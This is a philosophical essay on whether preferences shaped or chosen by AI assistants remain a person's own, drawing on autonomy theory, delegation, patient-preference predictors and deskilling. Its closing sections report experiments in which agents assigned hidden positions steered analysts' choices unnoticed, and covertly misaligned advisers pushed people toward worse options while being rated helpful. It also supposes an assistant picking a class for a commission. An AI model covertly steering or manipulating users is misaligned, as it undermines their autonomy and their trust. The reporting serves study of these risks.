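All historical theories face the objection that every preference has causes the person did not choose. Children get their first values from their parents and genes, and they later revise those values using standards that came from the same sources. Cyr builds on this objection to argue that people whose characters are entirely a matter of luck can be responsible for what they do, since everyone who is ever responsible had to start from such a character. Cyr sees no relevant difference between these people and someone like Beth, and concludes that Beth can be responsible for working late despite the brainwashing.

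Some philosophers argue that if causes outside our control fully determine our motives, then none of us governs ourselves, and mind control only makes this more obvious. The usual reply is that a preference without determining causes would be no more under a person's control. Followers of Kant add that we would still have to make our decisions even if we knew what caused them. For example, someone who could trace every influence on her taste in hobbies would still have to decide how to spend her free time.

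Christman concedes that no person is self-made, and his conditions require only that a person be able to accept her influences, not that she chose them. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, makes a similar point by quoting the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called autonomy without any external influence "a philosophical fantasy". This seems right, and it means that the assistant's role in causing Ana's love of pottery cannot by itself count against that love, any more than the uncle's role can count against the love of football.

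Cyr's own solution is to treat responsibility as a matter of degree. On his view, Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann, because she had less control over the values she acted on. She can make up the difference over time by reflecting on her new values and revising or endorsing them, which is also how children become more responsible as they grow up. Similarly, he thinks a bad man who does a good deed after a sudden religious conversion deserves some credit, but less than someone who had worked to become good.

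Cyr writes about responsibility, and authorship need not follow the same pattern. If it does, Ana's preference for pottery may be only partly hers after one term and more fully hers after a few years in which she has had real chances to give it up. That fits how people talk about their own tastes better than a yes or no does, but it is less helpful to a developer who must decide whether to let the assistant book the class.

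### Reasons and other people

According to another family of theories, a person governs herself if her motives respond to reasons. This means that she can understand the considerations for and against what she does, and would act differently if they were different enough. By this standard, brainwashing is a problem because it tends to leave people unable to see good reasons for changing their minds.

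The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises Othello as a counterexample. He kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she was unfaithful, and he might have been too jealous to take in any evidence to the contrary, but he was still the author of what he did. A defender can reply that Othello wanted to do only what he had good reason to do, so in one sense he never authorised the killing. That reply seems to set too strict a standard for authorship, since no one who acts on a serious mistake would meet it.

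A milder version requires only that people respond to their own reasoning, so that their conclusions follow from what they already believe and want. Which version a theory adopts affects how much it can object to. In *Autonomy, ethical*, Reath (1998) contrasts approaches that accept any values a person has formed on her own with approaches that treat seriously harmful or immoral values as a sign that something has gone wrong. The second kind allows criticism of a contented person's preferences, but only if the theorist decides for her which values are reasonable.

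In relational theories, a person's autonomy depends partly on how other people treat her. To form her own point of view, she needs enough self-respect and trust in her own judgement to set her own ends, and others can prevent her from developing that self-respect and trust. Stricter versions also require that she not live under other people's command. Under that requirement, a woman who freely and thoughtfully joins a convent stops being autonomous, so these versions seem to rule out a way of life because the theorist dislikes it. The milder requirement of self-trust mostly avoids this objection, because the nun may still trust her own judgement.

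### Options, and the fox who could not reach the grapes

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, along with certain mental abilities and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can choose when to eat and sleep, but all his choices are trivial, so he does not lead an autonomous life. One objection is that options alone don't make someone's desires her own, since the brainwashed Beth has as many options as before. Raz can answer with his independence condition, but that returns us to the question of which influences leave people independent.

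People who have few options and are content with them present a different problem. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour and he doesn't want them. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that adjust in this way to what is available. Elster thought autonomy should do for desires roughly what good judgement does for beliefs, and that the fox's new desire is not autonomous. The discomfort of wanting something out of reach changed what he wanted without his awareness. Someone who trains herself to want less is in a different position, because she knows what she is doing and has chosen to do it.

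Brehm gave a similar explanation of how his students came to think less of the articles they gave up. If Elster is right, some of the preferences people construct by choosing are suspect even when nobody else has interfered.

Donald Bruckner disagrees in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), arguing that adjusting to circumstances is often sensible. A runner with a ruined knee who comes to love swimming has an adaptive preference, and it would be odd to tell her that it doesn't count as her own. Bruckner's test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection, however it arose. This test gives the right answer for the swimmer, but it is still open to the problem of manipulated endorsement, because long deprivation can shape both people's preferences and the standards they use to judge them.

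Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), argues that it is a mistake to treat adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy. A woman who eats last and least may be bargaining shrewdly in a household where complaining would leave her worse off. Khader defines adaptive preferences as those that are at odds with a person's basic flourishing, that form in conditions bad for flourishing, and that there is reason to think the person would change under better conditions. Outsiders can then try to improve a woman's situation, preferably by working out with her what to change, without first declaring her incapable of knowing what she wants. But this approach requires an account of basic flourishing, which brings back the disagreement over objective values.

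Ana's case includes a mild instance of sour grapes. After a term of pottery in version C, she rates the choir well below it, although she has never sung in one. The low rating reflects where the assistant put her rather than anything she has learned about choirs, so it probably fails Elster's test. It would pass Bruckner's if she endorsed it on reflection, and Khader would have no reason to call it adaptive, since a person can flourish without singing. Her high rating of pottery, by contrast, rests on weeks of doing it, and learning what something is like is one of the better ways to acquire a preference.

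### What the theories conclude about Ana

The table shows how each condition applies when the assistant enrols Ana without asking. Where she has no preference at enrolment, it also shows how the condition applies to the preference she has after a term.

| Condition | A: she already wanted pottery | B: she would have settled on pottery | C: she would have loved whichever class came first | The decision to enrol |
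|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Preference hers, if she wants it to move her | Nothing to assess at enrolment; hers later if she endorses it | Same as B | Not hers; her own desire did not move her to enrol |
| A process she would not resist (Christman) | Hers, if she accepts how it arose | Nothing to assess at enrolment; hers later if she accepts how the class came about | Nothing to assess at enrolment; later verdict may depend on what broke the tie | No direct verdict; the condition concerns desires |
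| No sudden replacement of values (Mele) | No objection | No objection; she had no contrary values to replace | Same as B | No direct verdict; she did not perform the act |
| Response to reasons | Hers, if good reasons could change her mind | Nothing to assess at enrolment; same test later | Same as B, though the class supplies many of the reasons | Not hers; the assistant weighed the reasons |
| Adequate options (Raz) | Met if she can leave and has other ways to spend her evenings | Same as A | Same as A | Not hers; she had options but did not choose among them |
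| Supportive relations | Met if the assistant leaves her trust in her own judgement intact | Same as A | Same as A | Not hers; frequent bookings could weaken her self-trust |

Conditions on options and relationships concern Ana's circumstances, so they can apply before she has any preference. But the result is the same in all three versions. An assistant would fail these conditions if it filled every evening or made its user feel unable to choose a hobby, and a single class is unlikely to do either.

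Christman's theory is the most sensitive to what happened in version C. If the assistant chose pottery because the choir was full, Ana probably wouldn't mind learning this, and her preference would pass Christman's test. If the pottery studio had paid the assistant's maker a commission, she might well want to counteract the influence, perhaps by trying the choir, and her preference would fail. The verdict depends on what Ana knows about the process. "The assistant booked a class and I turned out to like it" is true in both cases, but it omits the commission. Christman asks for a "relevantly full" description, which presumably has to include the commission, but Ana can consider the commission only if someone tells her about it.

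None of the theories determines which class the assistant should book in version C. If it had booked the choir and she had come to love it, that love would have been hers on the same terms as her love of pottery, provided the assistant hadn't chosen in an underhand way. The theories' conditions can be used to judge whether a preference is her own once it exists. Before the booking, they can only rule out some ways of choosing, such as picking a class to earn the commission. Whether her later approval should justify what the assistant did is a separate question.

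The theories disagree less about the decision to enrol, which Ana did not make. Version A comes closest to being an exception. Frankfurt contrasts acting on one's own desire with being moved by an outside influence whose aim coincides with it. Neither describes Ana in Version A, because her desire led the assistant, rather than her, to book the class. Similarly, if a friend buys someone a concert ticket after hearing her hum the songs for weeks, we would normally say that the friend made the decision and that it was a good one.

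Ana did decide to turn up. In version A she probably went because she wanted to do pottery. In B and C she may have gone out of curiosity, or because she didn't want to waste the place. If she was content to act on that motive, going was her own decision by Frankfurt's standard. But she was deciding whether to attend a class she already had a place in, which is a much smaller decision than what to do with her evenings.

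If the assistant had suggested the class and Ana had agreed, the decision to enrol would also have been hers on most of these theories, even in version C. She would have needed a motive she endorsed, such as wanting company, and a real chance to say no, but not a preference for pottery. Whether her later love of pottery was her own would depend on the same tests as before.

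## Handing over a choice before having a view on it

If the assistant enrols Ana without asking, the decision to enrol is not hers. But suppose that, in the week she moved, she told it, "Find me something to do on Tuesday evenings. I don't mind what, just book it." The assistant books the pottery class, and she learns about it from the confirmation email. She has delegated the decision, much as users of OpenAI's dots do when they define what the agents may do on their own. It is less clear whether the booking is hers, because she delegated the choice before she had any view about it.

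### The case for delegation

The argument that the booking is hers has three premises:

1. People may decide which decisions to make themselves and which to leave to someone else.
2. A person who knowingly and freely leaves a decision to someone else exercises her autonomy in doing so.
3. If the delegate chooses accurately, keeps to her terms and leaves her able to undo the result, the choice has her authority behind it.

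The first premise reflects how people already live. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), Danaher says he leaves his tax returns to an accountant. He also cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. People who are short of money or time may have even less capacity for careful thought, since psychologists have linked such shortages to worse reasoning and self-control. Danaher suggests that an assistant could relieve some of that burden. A rule that Ana must choose her own evening class would take away her choice to spend that week thinking about something else.

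In support of the second premise, Danaher points out that someone who follows a recommendation without understanding it still controls the decision to defer, and can understand her own reasons for deferring. Ana, for example, might defer because she is tired and wants company. Danaher thinks a serious problem arises only if deferring becomes so automatic that she no longer decides to do it.

The third premise extends to software what we already accept about human agents. If someone asks a travel agent for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon, the flight the agent books is the traveller's choice, even though the traveller never saw the alternatives. Delegation can be legitimate even when the person has no preferences among the options. A diner who orders the chef's tasting menu has no ranking of the dishes and may not want one, but nobody would say that the chef has overridden him.

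Ana's case easily satisfies the first premise. Some tasks, such as writing a best man's speech, seem to require a person's own involvement, but she doesn't owe it to anyone to pick her own hobby. The second premise depends on what she knew when she gave the instruction. The third is harder to apply. In versions A and B, the assistant has a right class to book, but in version C any booking would count as accurate, so accuracy can't give one class more authority than the other.

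Ana's ability to undo the result also protects her less in version C. A right to cancel normally protects people because those who dislike an outcome will use it. Ana can leave the pottery class whenever she likes, but after a term she won't want to. Her remaining protection is any conditions she set when she handed over the choice, and all she told the assistant was that she didn't mind.

### What the instruction covers

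People who delegate usually choose the goal themselves and let someone else work out how to reach it. The traveller wants to be in Lisbon and leaves the agent to work out how to get there. Ana also hands over part of the goal, because her instruction lets the assistant decide what she will learn to care about. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that assistance usually presupposes something settled, such as a task, a goal or a life plan. Many consequential decisions come before that, while the person is still working out what a possible future would mean to her.

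A common definition of an AI assistant has the same gap. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) quotes Iason Gabriel and colleagues, who define an assistant as an agent that plans and acts on a user's behalf "in line with the user's expectations". This means avoiding actions that would surprise the user. The restriction is sensible if the user has settled habits, but it doesn't help the assistant choose between pottery and a choir for Ana, because neither would surprise her much.

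Defenders of delegation can reply that people often consent to things without knowing how they will be changed by them. A student who lets a university assign her a room-mate accepts that the allocation may decide who her closest friends are. She doesn't need to know which friends she will make, as long as she knows roughly what kind of effect to expect. This reply seems right to me, but it applies to Ana only if she knew that she would probably grow attached to whatever the assistant booked. When she said "I don't mind", she may have meant only that she knew little about either class and assumed the choice was unimportant.

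The instruction also gives no rule for breaking a tie. If the assistant chose pottery because its maker gets a commission from the studio, Ana did not agree to that just by leaving the matter open. Danaher acknowledges that most assistants come from companies with commercial aims. He replies that churches and states influenced people's choices for centuries before software did. But that doesn't show that Ana authorised this particular influence, which the argument from delegation requires.

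### Predicting what patients would want

The most developed debate about deciding for someone based on a prediction comes from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops and who suffers severe brain damage. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

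Relatives in this position are often expected to use substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would choose if she could. They find this difficult and distressing. Even under ideal research conditions, they predict patients' choices only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical alternative, the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about hypothetical medical situations and record characteristics such as their age, religion and marital status. A model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of groups. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*,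 treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations across a population.

Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version: a language model further trained on material from or about the patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers. It would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how she would want others to decide. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that other researchers have since built a similar prototype that was up to 70.6 per cent accurate. Its developers say this matches or exceeds typical estimates for human surrogates. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the proposal as overly optimistic.

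Some critics would object even if predictions improved, because they think respecting a patient means acting on her reasons, which they say a machine cannot appreciate. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to appreciate a patient's reasons. If a man recently told his daughter that he would refuse a treatment, she respects his autonomy by reporting this, even if she never learned why. But the daughter is passing on a decision her father made, whereas a model that infers his wishes from old emails may attribute to him a decision he never made. The reply therefore shows that a delegate needn't understand the reasons for a preference, but not that predicting a preference is as good as being told it.

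How much this matters depends on what one thinks autonomy is. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, distinguishes two views. One treats autonomy as authenticity, meaning that decisions fit the patient's preferences, and better predictions can serve that. The other treats it as sovereignty, meaning that the patient weighs the options and decides, which makes prediction seem futile. But a relative's best guess is just as futile on this second view, so the objection gives no reason to prefer the family to the software.

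Another objection, from the philosopher Mainz, is that patients may have second-order preferences about how others work out what they want. A patient might accept a prediction based on a medical questionnaire but not one based on her social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that people could choose in advance whether to allow a predictor and which data it may use, and that this choice is itself an act of self-determination. This is the second premise of the case for delegation, and it is convincing here because a patient who authorises a predictor while she is well has decided something about how others will treat her later.

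The precedent supports AI assistants less than it might seem to, because S cannot choose. Someone else has to decide about her treatment, so if the predictor judges her preferences better than her relatives do, that is a strong argument for using it. Ana can choose, so predicting her tastes better than her sister does not establish that an assistant should book anything without her. The medical idea closest to her situation comes from Ballantyne and Style, two commentators on the proposal, who suggest using the predictor to draft an advance directive that the person could edit and approve while still competent.

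Unformed preferences also complicate the medical debate. Incapacitated patients cannot say whether a prediction was right, and illness may have changed those who recover, so researchers test predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases. But someone who has never thought about tube feeding may form a view only when the researcher asks, as people seem to do with unfamiliar gambles. The predictor would then be forecasting a view she formed in response to the question, and a high score would not show that she had a preference beforehand.

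If a patient's wishes can't settle the matter, doctors and relatives can decide based on her best interests. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes this as choosing whatever best promotes her overall well-being. Ana's assistant could do the same and book whichever class would be better for her. That might be a good way to break the tie, but the justification would then be that the class is good for her, not that the assistant knows what she wants.

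### A correct prediction is not a choice

Version B is the best case for acting on a forecast, since Ana would have settled on pottery anyway. Critics object that the assistant still did not let her choose it. Suppose a man knows that his wife will order the fish. She still makes the choice if he keeps this to himself, but if he orders for her before she opens the menu, she gets the same fish without having chosen it.

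Schiller and colleagues suggest that very accurate assistants could reduce people's sense that the future is open. They also ask whether someone can fully own a plan that an assistant predicted correctly and perhaps carried out. The example of the fish suggests that prediction alone is not much of a threat. The question about ownership is harder to dismiss, because endorsing a plan afterwards is different from having made it.

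What Ana loses by not choosing depends on why the choice was worth making. Danaher distinguishes the value of doing something oneself from the value of its result. When friends divide a restaurant bill, only the right sum matters, so they lose nothing by using a calculator. But part of the value of an affectionate message may be that the sender was thinking of the other person while writing it. Choosing an evening class has both kinds of value. Ana might find the search a chore, or she might enjoy wandering around her new neighbourhood and looking through studio windows.

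Comparing the classes herself would also teach her what she was turning down and why. If she had picked pottery because the choir rehearsed too far away, she would have a reason to reconsider when the choir moved to a hall on her street. If the assistant had made the comparison and kept no record of its reasons, she might not notice that anything relevant had changed.

Even so, delegation seems acceptable in version B. Ana knew she was giving up the search, and the assistant booked the class she would have chosen. Someone who thinks Ana must search for herself has to explain why her decision to skip the search doesn't count.

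### Choices that settle who someone will be

This defence is weaker when the decision helps determine what kind of person someone becomes. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices are hard because the options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. Suppose someone can't decide between careers in law and music. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law should settle the matter, but often it doesn't. Chang holds that in such cases a person can give herself a new reason to pursue one option by committing to it. By committing to music, she partly makes herself someone for whom music is the right career.

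On this view, an assistant could pick a career for Ana, but it could not commit to it for her. Better data would not help, because she isn't missing a fact about which career is best. She could still commit after the assistant had picked, as people sometimes do with careers they fell into. In a case like version C, however, she would commit after the experience had changed her preferences. By the end of term she much prefers one option, so she is no longer choosing between options on a par.

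Ji raises a similar concern, drawing on Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions that change a person and are hard to reverse. Ullmann-Margalit distinguished opting, in which someone confronts such a decision as her own, from drifting, in which she takes small steps without noticing that they add up to a commitment. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting. For example, a student might accept the career that a system ranks as the best fit for her and feel that she has made a considered decision.

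Such a ranking can also make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Ji cites L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change what a person values, so the person can't fully assess them beforehand. An assistant may be able to estimate how likely a student is to complete a medical degree, but it can't tell her, from her present point of view, what being a doctor will mean to her.

A single pottery class is not a decision of this kind, but the assistant could follow it with a weekend workshop and a shared studio, and five years later Ana might be a professional potter who never decided to become one. People drift into careers without AI too, and Ji accepts that a life someone drifted into can be satisfying. The objection is that Ana never had an occasion to consider the change as a whole. An assistant could give her one, perhaps by pausing before it books the studio to point out how much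 of her week pottery now takes up.

### Losing the habit of deciding

Critics also worry that repeated delegation weakens people's abilities. Danaher examines the writer Nicholas Carr's version of this argument, that relying on automation weakens our capacity to think. In one experiment Carr cites, people solved a logic puzzle with or without on-screen hints. Those with hints were faster at first, but those without them later solved it more efficiently, and after eight months they remembered better how to solve it.

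Danaher accepts that people get worse at tasks they stop doing, but denies that this is always bad. His bank's software now tracks his spending, a task he found boring and did badly, and he saves more money as a result. He thinks Carr has to show either that the decline spreads beyond the delegated task or that it affects an ability so valuable that losing it would make life much worse.

The ability to form one's own values is a good candidate for the second. Buijsman and colleagues agree that some losses are harmless, such as a programmer's ability to write code unaided if she can produce better code with an assistant. They consider losing control over one's values much more serious. They suggest that calculators did little harm partly because they are reliable and their serious errors are easy to spot. Errors are harder to spot when an assistant chooses people's hobbies. In version C, Ana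 would be happy with either booking, so nothing would show her that she should have thought about it herself.

The direct evidence, however, comes from other kinds of tasks, which have better and worse answers that an examiner can check. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which doctors who relied on AI became less confident in their own diagnoses and auditors who worked mainly with support software became worse at auditing. In another study, students who had used AI prompts to review each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once the prompts were gone. Buijsman and colleagues concede that this may show dependence rather than a lost skill, since the study did not follow students over the long term. None of the studies measured whether people became worse at working out what they care about.

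It is still plausible that they would. People work out what they care about by imagining alternatives, trying them and noticing their reactions, and they seem to get better at this with practice. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* makes this argument about deliberation in general, and warns that technology which replaces judgement could leave people with the status of autonomous individuals but without the habits autonomy requires. Ana would still get practice at noticing her reactions when she tries pottery, but less at thinking of things to try. One booking would hardly matter, but letting an assistant choose her hobbies, holidays and friends for ten years might.

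The obvious remedy is to keep some choices for oneself. Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people regularly practise important skills unaided, as pilots already do. They also propose "positive friction", deliberate interruptions that prompt users to reflect, but acknowledge that its effectiveness needs more testing. The philosopher Philipp Koralus would go further and build assistants that help people reason their way to their own views.

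### What people say they would delegate

For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 scenarios in which an AI agent could take over a task, five in each of nine areas of life. From April to July 2026, they showed each of 289 American adults one randomly chosen scenario per area and asked how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Answers ran from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

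| Area | Average amount people would hand over (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Answers varied widely around the averages. In personal finance, respondents chose to hand over the entire task in 17 per cent of answers and none of it in 19 per cent. In mental health, they chose to hand over none of it in 32 per cent of answers, but all of it in 10 per cent. Across all areas, they chose to hand over the entire task in only 15 per cent of answers.

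Trust was the strongest predictor of how much people would delegate. Each additional point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more delegation after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for other factors. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. But after the same adjustments, how much people thought a task affected their long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference to how much they would delegate. This is some evidence against the idea that people instinctively keep identity-shaping choices for themselves. The philosophical argument is about which choices people have reason to keep, so this finding doesn't refute it.

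Wheeler and colleagues also asked people who wanted at least some AI involvement to describe how the AI should do the task. Many wanted it to do much of the work while they kept the final say, which the paper calls bounded autonomy. One wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But by the paper's count, only 8.8 per cent of usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or another form of final control. Others may have taken such control for granted, and 66 per cent described the AI as helping or working alongside them. People who wanted no AI involvement were not asked, although they presumably want to keep final authority too.

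The respondents reacted to hypothetical scenarios, and most already liked AI and used it often. The survey also didn't measure whether they had a view about the outcome before delegating. Someone who would let an agent book a trip may have already chosen the destination, or may be happy to go anywhere.

People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. They might have learned from experience that it was useful, or those who liked delegating might have been quicker to try it. Using an assistant might also make people want to delegate more, in which case their willingness to hand over decisions would itself be partly a constructed preference. A survey that each person answers only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

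### Where the two sides differ

Critics and defenders would mostly agree that Ana's assistant may pick a beginners' class on Tuesdays for under £100 if she asks for one, but shouldn't choose her religion because she once told it to organise her life. Much of the disagreement is about cases in between, and it depends on four conditions.

A narrow instruction makes it clearer what the person has authorised, because it gives the assistant terms it can keep or break. An instruction like "I don't mind what" is broader and less specific, and it becomes harder to defend if it stays in force for years while the person's circumstances change.

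The higher the stakes, the more a person loses by not choosing for herself. Defenders of delegation can point out that most decisions are small and that people need to save their attention for the large ones. Critics can answer that small decisions may add up to a large one, so limiting the size of each delegated decision would not be enough.

Both sides also want decisions to be reversible, but they may disagree about what that requires. A defender might be satisfied if Ana can cancel the class and get her money back. A critic would also require that the alternatives remain open and that she can still take them seriously.

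The last condition is whether the assistant's act determines the preference by which the person will later judge it. In versions A and B it doesn't, so Ana can assess the booking by standards that don't depend on it, and delegation works much as it does with a travel agent. In version C it does, so her later approval can't show that the assistant chose well, and her right to cancel protects her only until she has become attached to the class.

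An assistant could take account of this by booking one trial session of each class before committing Ana to a term. She would then delegate the search and the paperwork but choose between pottery and the choir herself, with some experience of both. The order of the sessions might still influence her, and the trial would take an extra evening. That would be excessive for choosing a brand of coffee, but it is little time for choosing a hobby she may keep for decades.

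## Whether people can tell whose decision it was

If Ana could tell when her assistant had steered her, she could correct for it by treating her new enthusiasm for pottery with some suspicion, or by trying the choir. Christman's test of whether she would resist the way a preference arose also relies on this ability. Researchers have run several experiments that compare how much an AI system influences people with how much of that influence they notice, and they usually find a gap.

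In an early example, most people did not notice the influence of a biased writing assistant (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023). *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites later work in which warning people about the bias did not reduce its effect. An interactive assistant also changed people's attitudes more than the same suggestions did as static text.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a trial to test the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the trial.

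### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported the trial's results in October 2026. The participants were 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent but had not said how to measure productivity.

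Along the way, each analyst had to make four decisions, and a competent person could defend either option in each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs;
- whether to compare changes over time between farms or to compare their levels and adjust for other differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms only or on the whole membership;
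- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more.

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, each of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to change whether it met the board's threshold.

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions. Because the flips were independent of the farms and the analysts, agreement above 50 per cent had to come from the agent's influence.

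On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. A little arithmetic turns this into an estimate of how many decisions the coin settled. Suppose that a share *q* of decisions would follow the agent whichever way the coin landed, and that the analyst would make the rest in the same way regardless. The coin agrees with those remaining decisions half the time, so the rate of agreement is

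$$q + \frac{1 - q}{2} = 0.86, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = 0.72$$

By this estimate, analysts would have chosen differently in about seven in ten of these decisions if the coin had landed the other way. The true share could be slightly higher if some analysts chose an option because the agent opposed it.

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less clear. Its assigned position moved that choice by an estimated 17 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The agent could also affect the recommendation through the four earlier analytical decisions. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the coin flips for those decisions to predict whether an analyst would recommend extending or ending the service. Their predictions were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more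 common answer.

The analysts later remembered most of their decisions accurately, so this was not choice blindness. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, adds that nobody suspected the agent's positions had been assigned. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

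The ownership figure is the weakest part of this evidence. With 50 people, 52 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and nearly half of the analysts did not claim the larger share. The 15 per cent figure doesn't show that analysts denied the agent's influence, because people who must justify a statistical method normally give statistical reasons, and would probably do so even if a colleague had suggested the method. But a manager reading these justifications would have had little sign that the agent had shaped the analysis.

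The trial was also limited to one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Just under a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started, but this seems unlikely to explain an effect as large as the main one. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, notes that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how far people followed the agent. A sample of 50 could easily miss such differences.

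Ordinary agents have no hidden instruction to take a side, so the trial may exaggerate what happens in practice. But they still have leanings. Without an assigned position, the agent chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Analysts who follow such an agent are all following the same default.

### Persuasion and going along

The trial cannot show why the analysts agreed with the agent. Some may have found its arguments convincing. Others may have had no strong view and accepted a reasonable proposal to get on with the task. The trial would record both groups as agreeing, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which was larger.

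Some of the results suggest that analysts went along with the agent's position. The agent stated its position before the analyst did on 77 per cent of decisions, and the researchers think many analysts had no view at that point. On 39 per cent of decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely volunteered reasons why a competent person might choose the other option.

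Other results look more like persuasion. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. But they might have switched because the argument was good, or because they assumed the agent knew more. Similarly, the repeated arguments might be the reasons that convinced people, or explanations they came up with afterwards, as in the choice-blindness experiments.

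People who go along with an AI may end up persuaded by it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as unable to hold a real opinion or as having a fixed one, so participants probably saw little point in trying to change its position. If so, people may leave an agent's argument unanswered because replying seems futile, and come to believe it partly because they did not argue back.

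The difference affects whose decision it was. On most theories of autonomy, an analyst who weighed the agent's argument and accepted it made the decision herself. An analyst who deliberately left the choice of method to the agent at least decided to delegate, as Ana did when she asked for something to do on Tuesdays. The hardest case is an analyst who deferred without deciding to, and then felt that she had chosen. To find out how common this was, researchers could have the agent state its position without arguments and see whether people still followed it. They could also ask the same analysts to do a similar task alone a month later. Those whom the agent had persuaded should tend to make the same choices again.

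Going along with the agent may also have been sensible. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent. People working without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. But there were only 11 of them, and according to 新智元 they had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. If the agent did prevent errors, analysts had a good reason to rely on it for the code. That reason doesn't extend to choices between two equally defensible methods, but people who find an adviser reliable on one kind of question may not ask whether it deserves the same trust on another.

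### Preferences, values and political views

The analysts were making professional judgements, but Ana's case is about what she likes. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues that measured preferences directly. Its 233 participants rated four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, then talked to an AI adviser and rated the options again. The researchers had designed one option in each case to be the best. Some participants got a neutral adviser, and others got one of two advisers secretly set up to promote a worse option.

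The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by a factor of about five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in spending decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Most people still found these advisers helpful. For emotional decisions, 86.5 per cent found one helpful and 75.6 per cent the other, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral adviser. The gap was wider for spending decisions, at 86.8 and 78.9 per cent compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser, so some people may have sensed that something was wrong. Helpfulness ratings are the kind of feedback that companies collect, but they don't measure whether people feel that a decision is their own.

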